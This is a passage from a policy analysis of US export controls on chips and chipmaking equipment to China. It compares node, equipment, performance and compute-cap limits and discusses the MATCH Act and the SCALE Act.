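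McFaul and Bresnick take this as support for the controls. China's best models come from commercial laboratories, so slowing those laboratories also slows the army. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 1,560 different winners among 2,857 AI-related military awards. Controls aimed at particular military suppliers would have trouble keeping up with that many, while a limit on the whole country's chips would affect all of them.

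The argument is reasonable, but it implies that the PLA falls behind only if Chinese laboratories do. Their best models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and an army usually takes longer than that to adopt new software. Published models also stay available, whatever later happens to the chip supply.

Scale matters more if the PLA wants to use AI widely, for example to watch thousands of video feeds or serve every headquarters at once. McGuire estimated in late 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. That gap would affect a military that depends on domestic chips, but the government could give the PLA priority, and civilian companies would bear most of the shortage. If the PLA wanted 100,000 Ascends, it would need about 7% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make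 in 2026.

### What a 7nm manufacturing limit would deny an army

A 7nm limit would barely affect China's missile electronics and radar amplifiers. It would also allow exascale simulation, target recognition on a drone, and small clusters that run models others have trained. China can make chips for all of this at 7nm or older nodes, or buy the few it can't make.

The limit would hurt an army most where electrical power is scarce. By TSMC's figures, a satellite with 100 watts for computing could process 43% more images or radio signals with 5nm chips than with 7nm ones, and the gap grows as other countries move to 3nm and 2nm. Power is also scarce on a small drone, because a heavier battery shortens its flight. However, an army that needs only a few thousand chips can avoid these disadvantages by using foreign ones.

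That makes the limit more important in a long war. Smuggled chips and second-hand Jetsons are enough for a laboratory, but an army that loses thousands of drones a week needs a steady supply, and a blockade could cut off imports from Taiwan and South Korea. The PLA would then depend on SMIC for any advanced chips beyond its stockpiles. It would have plenty of 7nm drone processors if SMIC's factories kept running, but those factories rely on foreign lithography machines that need spare parts and servicing.

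A stricter limit would have denied the PLA more chips. BIS's legal threshold for Chinese factories is 16/14nm. If it had held, China could not make 7nm processors at home for drones, or probably for LineShine. The PLA would still have had nearly all the chips it needs for missiles.

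## Limits set on equipment, performance or quantity instead of nodes

SMIC got past the 16/14nm threshold largely with lithography machines it could buy legally. American researchers and politicians have since proposed limits on other things, such as the machines in a factory, the speed of a chip, or the total computing power of a country. Comparing these limits with a node threshold means asking whether anyone can measure them, whether they stay meaningful as technology advances, how companies get round them, and what they cost American and allied firms.

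| Limit on | Measurement | As technology advances | Main way round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Easy under a microscope | Covers more and more ordinary chips | Buying machines for an "older" factory | Lost orders for foundries and toolmakers |
| Equipment | Easy, since the machines are few and large | Matters less as Chinese toolmakers improve | Buying early | Lost sales for Dutch and Japanese firms too |
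| Speed of a chip | Easy in a laboratory | Falls further behind the best chips | Designing chips just under the limit | Lost sales for chip designers |
| Speed relative to China's best chip | Hard | Moves with Chinese industry | The same | A limit that can change every year |
| Total computing power | Very hard | Moves with American industry | Smuggling and renting | Licences that depend on competitors' sales |

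### Which machines to control

Before the broad controls of 2022, Khan (2021) set out the choices in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, written for CSET. To slow the building of Chinese chip factories, the United States and its allies could control lithography machines, all the other "chokepoint" machines, or both. A chokepoint is something China needs for advanced chips and can get only from the United States and its allies. Khan recommended that these governments normally refuse licences for EUV and immersion DUV machines in particular.

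The options differ in which governments have to cooperate. Dutch and Japanese companies make all the advanced DUV machines, so a limit on lithography alone fails if either government refuses. The US government can do more on its own to limit other machines. Three of the five companies that hold 80–85% of the world equipment market are American, according to McGuire.

Khan proposed strict limits on chipmaking machines and a fairly liberal policy on chips. China would stay dependent on imported chips, and the allies would block only dangerous uses, such as nuclear weapons design or surveillance. Washington has since restricted both machines and chips.

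In November 2025, McGuire told Congress that the equipment controls had slowed China but left gaps, mainly because allied rules were narrower than American ones.

| | American rules | Dutch and Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced machines, anywhere in China | Blocked, except some DUV machines | About the same |
| Other machines, to advanced Chinese factories | Blocked | Mostly allowed |
| Servicing at those factories | Blocked | Mostly allowed |
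| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most large firms | Mostly allowed |

Restrictions on servicing matter most in the short term because they affect machines that China already owns, which a ban on new machines does not. McGuire thinks that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's servicing, and told Congress that allied firms still had staff inside SMIC and Huawei factories. It is hard to say how quickly production would fall if servicing stopped, since SMIC may have stored spare parts and its engineers would have a strong incentive to learn the repairs.

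A ban on parts would slow China's replacement of foreign machines, because Chinese toolmakers still need foreign components. McGuire estimated that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips at 90nm.

McGuire also wants the limits to cover all of China, because the same DUV machine can work in a 28nm factory or a 7nm one. A list of forbidden factories can't keep up with companies that build quickly and have complicated ownership.

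### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties turned much of this into a bill in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer below. If the bill set a limit on overlay, a toolmaker could avoid it by selling a slightly less accurate machine, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 to stay within the limits on chips.

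The bill also covers tools for making the vertical connections in stacked chips, so it would affect HBM as well as processors. Its ban on servicing extends to remote help, software updates and training. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China.

Beyond these named machines, the bill controls any machine that China cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This test is sensible, because if China can already make a machine, blocking it loses foreign firms sales and denies China little. But the original bill applies the test as of the day it becomes law, so a machine could stay on the list after Chinese toolmakers catch up, until the law expires after five years.

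The MATCH Act keeps the node threshold. A factory falls under its strictest rules if it makes "advanced-node" chips, which the bill defines by the existing 16/14nm rule, or if it has ties to certain companies, including Huawei and SMIC.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, which could be extended once by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would claim authority over their companies' exports to China, including any machine with more than "zero percent" controlled American content. A softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gave allies 240 days and let officials choose the machines. It also replaced the flat refusal of licences with a presumption of denial, which allows exceptions.

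AIP's legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. In December, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) again gave the deadline as 150 days.

So the bill doesn't legally need allies' agreement. Washington has leverage because ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced machines contain parts that only American firms make. But it would still need allied governments' help to find out what Dutch engineers repair in Shanghai, and an angry government has less reason to cooperate.

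The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since June. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch government at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and denied that European controls leak.

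葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. China provides about 20% of ASML's sales, so if that share would otherwise stay the same, the loss would equal about half of the company's Chinese business. The bill also has a commercial purpose. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that gaps in allied rules let foreign toolmakers make sales that their American competitors can't.

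The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The next day, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final version included the MATCH Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

### What a speed limit catches and misses

A limit on speed applies to the finished chip, whatever process made it. It can cover a large 28nm accelerator that a node threshold would miss, without restricting a 3nm phone processor. A laboratory can also test whether a chip exceeds the limit, but choosing what to measure is difficult.

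The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a high TPP and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its processing performance the same, and sold it as the A800. In 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density. Neither TPP nor performance density covers memory, so Nvidia could still give its next chip for China, the H20, fast memory.

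A speed limit for each chip also doesn't restrict quantity, so a company can buy any number of chips just under the limit, as Chinese companies did with the H20. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called this kind of problem "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" in a letter to the Commerce Department.

A fixed limit also becomes stricter over time relative to the best chips. When BIS chose the TPP limit of 4,800, it was just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia's B300 now reaches 54,000, more than 11 times the limit. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000, so the limit can require Nvidia to get a licence to sell China a chip slower than one China already makes. That is hard to justify on security grounds, at least if China can make enough of its own chips.

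### A limit that follows China's best chip

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, proposed a moving limit in the 2025 letter. He objected to setting the limit as a share of American performance, because it would rise with each new American chip. A limit of half the B300's speed, for example, would be a TPP of 27,000, more than three times that of the Ascend 950.

Moolenaar's SCALE Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), would instead allow exports up to 110% of the best AI chip that China makes at scale. If that chip is the Ascend 950PR, the limits on speed and memory bandwidth are:

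1.1 × 8,000 = 8,800 TPP

1.1 × 1.6 = 1.76 terabytes per second

Nvidia's H100, with a TPP of 15,824, is far too fast. The H20 is slow enough, but its memory runs at 4 terabytes per second, so it fails the memory test. Huawei says the memory in its other version of the chip, the 950DT, also runs at about 4 terabytes per second. If officials based the memory limit on that version, the limit would be 4.4 terabytes per second, and the H20 would pass and Nvidia could sell it.

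"At scale" is just as hard to pin down. The bill counts a chip only if its production can meet at least 25% of yearly Chinese demand for AI hardware. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 imply sales of about 2 million AI chips in China, or 4 million a year, so a chip would need production of 1 million. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 give these results:

| Counted as one chip | Production | Share of sales |
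|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR alone | 750,000 | 19% |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT together | 1,070,000 | 27% |

If the two versions of the 950 count separately, no Chinese chip qualifies, and the bill requires officials to refuse every export. If they count as one, Nvidia can sell chips with a TPP of up to 8,800. Sales are also a poor measure of demand when buyers can't get all the chips they want. If demand is actually twice sales, the 950 doesn't qualify even if its versions count as one.

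Officials would also have to know where each chip came from, because the bill counts only chips physically made in China. The Ascend 910C is faster than the 950, with a TPP of about 12,500, but TSMC probably made most of its processor dies. Moolenaar has argued that Huawei's flagship was made "in Taiwan and South Korea" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). The bill doesn't specify how to treat a chip with a processor from SMIC and memory from Samsung.

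Mistakes would tend to last, because officials could lower the limit only if they told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it. An overestimate of Huawei's production in one year would therefore allow exports of better American chips in later years too. The limit would also rise when Huawei's chips improved. If a chip twice as fast as the 950 reached the required volume, the limit on TPP would be 17,600 and the H100 would pass the speed test.

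For now, an export limit set 10% above the performance of Huawei's best chip would be far below that of Nvidia's leading chips. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

Another condition could stop sales almost completely. An exporter would have to certify that the total TPP of a product sold to China is no more than half of what it has shipped of the same product to American customers. Nvidia made the H20 for China, and if it ships none in the United States, it couldn't sell any to China. The condition would end the practice of designing chips to fit the limit, but it works against the bill's stated aim of crowding Chinese chips out of their home market.

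PolicySoup's bill tracker page *SCALE Act* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 15 April and still in committee. The SCALE Act was not one of the three export control bills that The Business Times reported were in the defence bill.

### Counting a country's computing power

Moolenaar's 2025 letter also proposed capping China's total computing power at 10% of the American total. When reviewing each licence application, officials would consider the sum of China's own chip production and the chips sold into China. The SCALE Act lowers the cap to 5% and counts more, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Officials would normally refuse an export that took China past the cap, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026).

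ChinaTalk's estimate for spring 2026 shows how much the definition matters. Its figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the American share at 72%, which would be about 14.4 million.

| What officials count | H100-equivalents | Share of American total | Proposed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips and legal imports (2025 letter) | 1.36 million | 9% | 10% |
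| The same, plus smuggled and rented chips (SCALE Act) | 2.84 million | 20% | 5% |

China was just below the first cap and at four times the second, so officials would probably start by refusing nearly all licences under the SCALE Act, even for chips well below the 110% limit. The second cap would be pointless if it stopped applying once China had passed it, though a lawyer might argue that a new sale can't "cause" China to exceed a cap it has already exceeded.

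The cap is 5% of 14.4 million, or 720,000 H100-equivalents. That is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling alone, which runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The count also depends on the unit used. The 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. The bill requires officials to count both, so China could be below the cap on one measure and far above it on the other.

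Unlike the other limits, a cap on quantity directly addresses what matters for AI, which is how much computing power Chinese developers have compared with American ones, and it needs no revision when chips get faster. But Washington can enforce it only by refusing exports and access to rented chips. If SMIC and CXMT expand enough for China to exceed the cap with domestic chips alone, those refusals cannot bring it back under.

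Companies would find a cap hard to plan around. Whether Nvidia got a licence could depend on how many chips AMD had sold to China that year, how many Huawei had made, and how fast American data centres were growing.

### Wider sales or a wider ban

Jensen Huang has long argued for looser controls, and Nvidia led successful lobbying in 2025 to keep another export bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. The best argument for wide sales is that developers who can buy Nvidia hardware have little reason to fix Huawei's programming tools. Sales also earn money for American research. Khan's 2021 proposal accepted part of this argument, since it relied on China continuing to buy foreign chips.

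Beijing has limited H20 imports itself, so American willingness to sell isn't enough to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, which weakens the argument for selling to them. While those developers are short of computing power and Huawei is short of memory, an extra Nvidia chip probably adds to China's total instead of replacing a Huawei chip. That could change if Huawei gets enough memory to meet demand.

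Supporters of a wider ban start from that point. The AI Overwatch Act, which was also in the defence bill in December, would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, the third export bill in the package, is meant to make diverted chips easier to trace. A ban on Blackwell-class chips is much easier to apply than the 110% rule because nobody has to estimate Huawei's output. It also protects most of the American lead in computing power, which IFP expected to shrink sharply if Nvidia could sell a reduced Blackwell chip.

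The risk of a ban on American chips is that Chinese buyers spend the money on Huawei chips instead, which would help to pay for new factories at SMIC and CXMT. The equipment controls determine how serious this risk is. If SMIC can't buy immersion machines or get its old ones repaired, the extra revenue will add little 7nm capacity for some years. If it can, the revenue will gradually pay for the capacity to replace the American chips.
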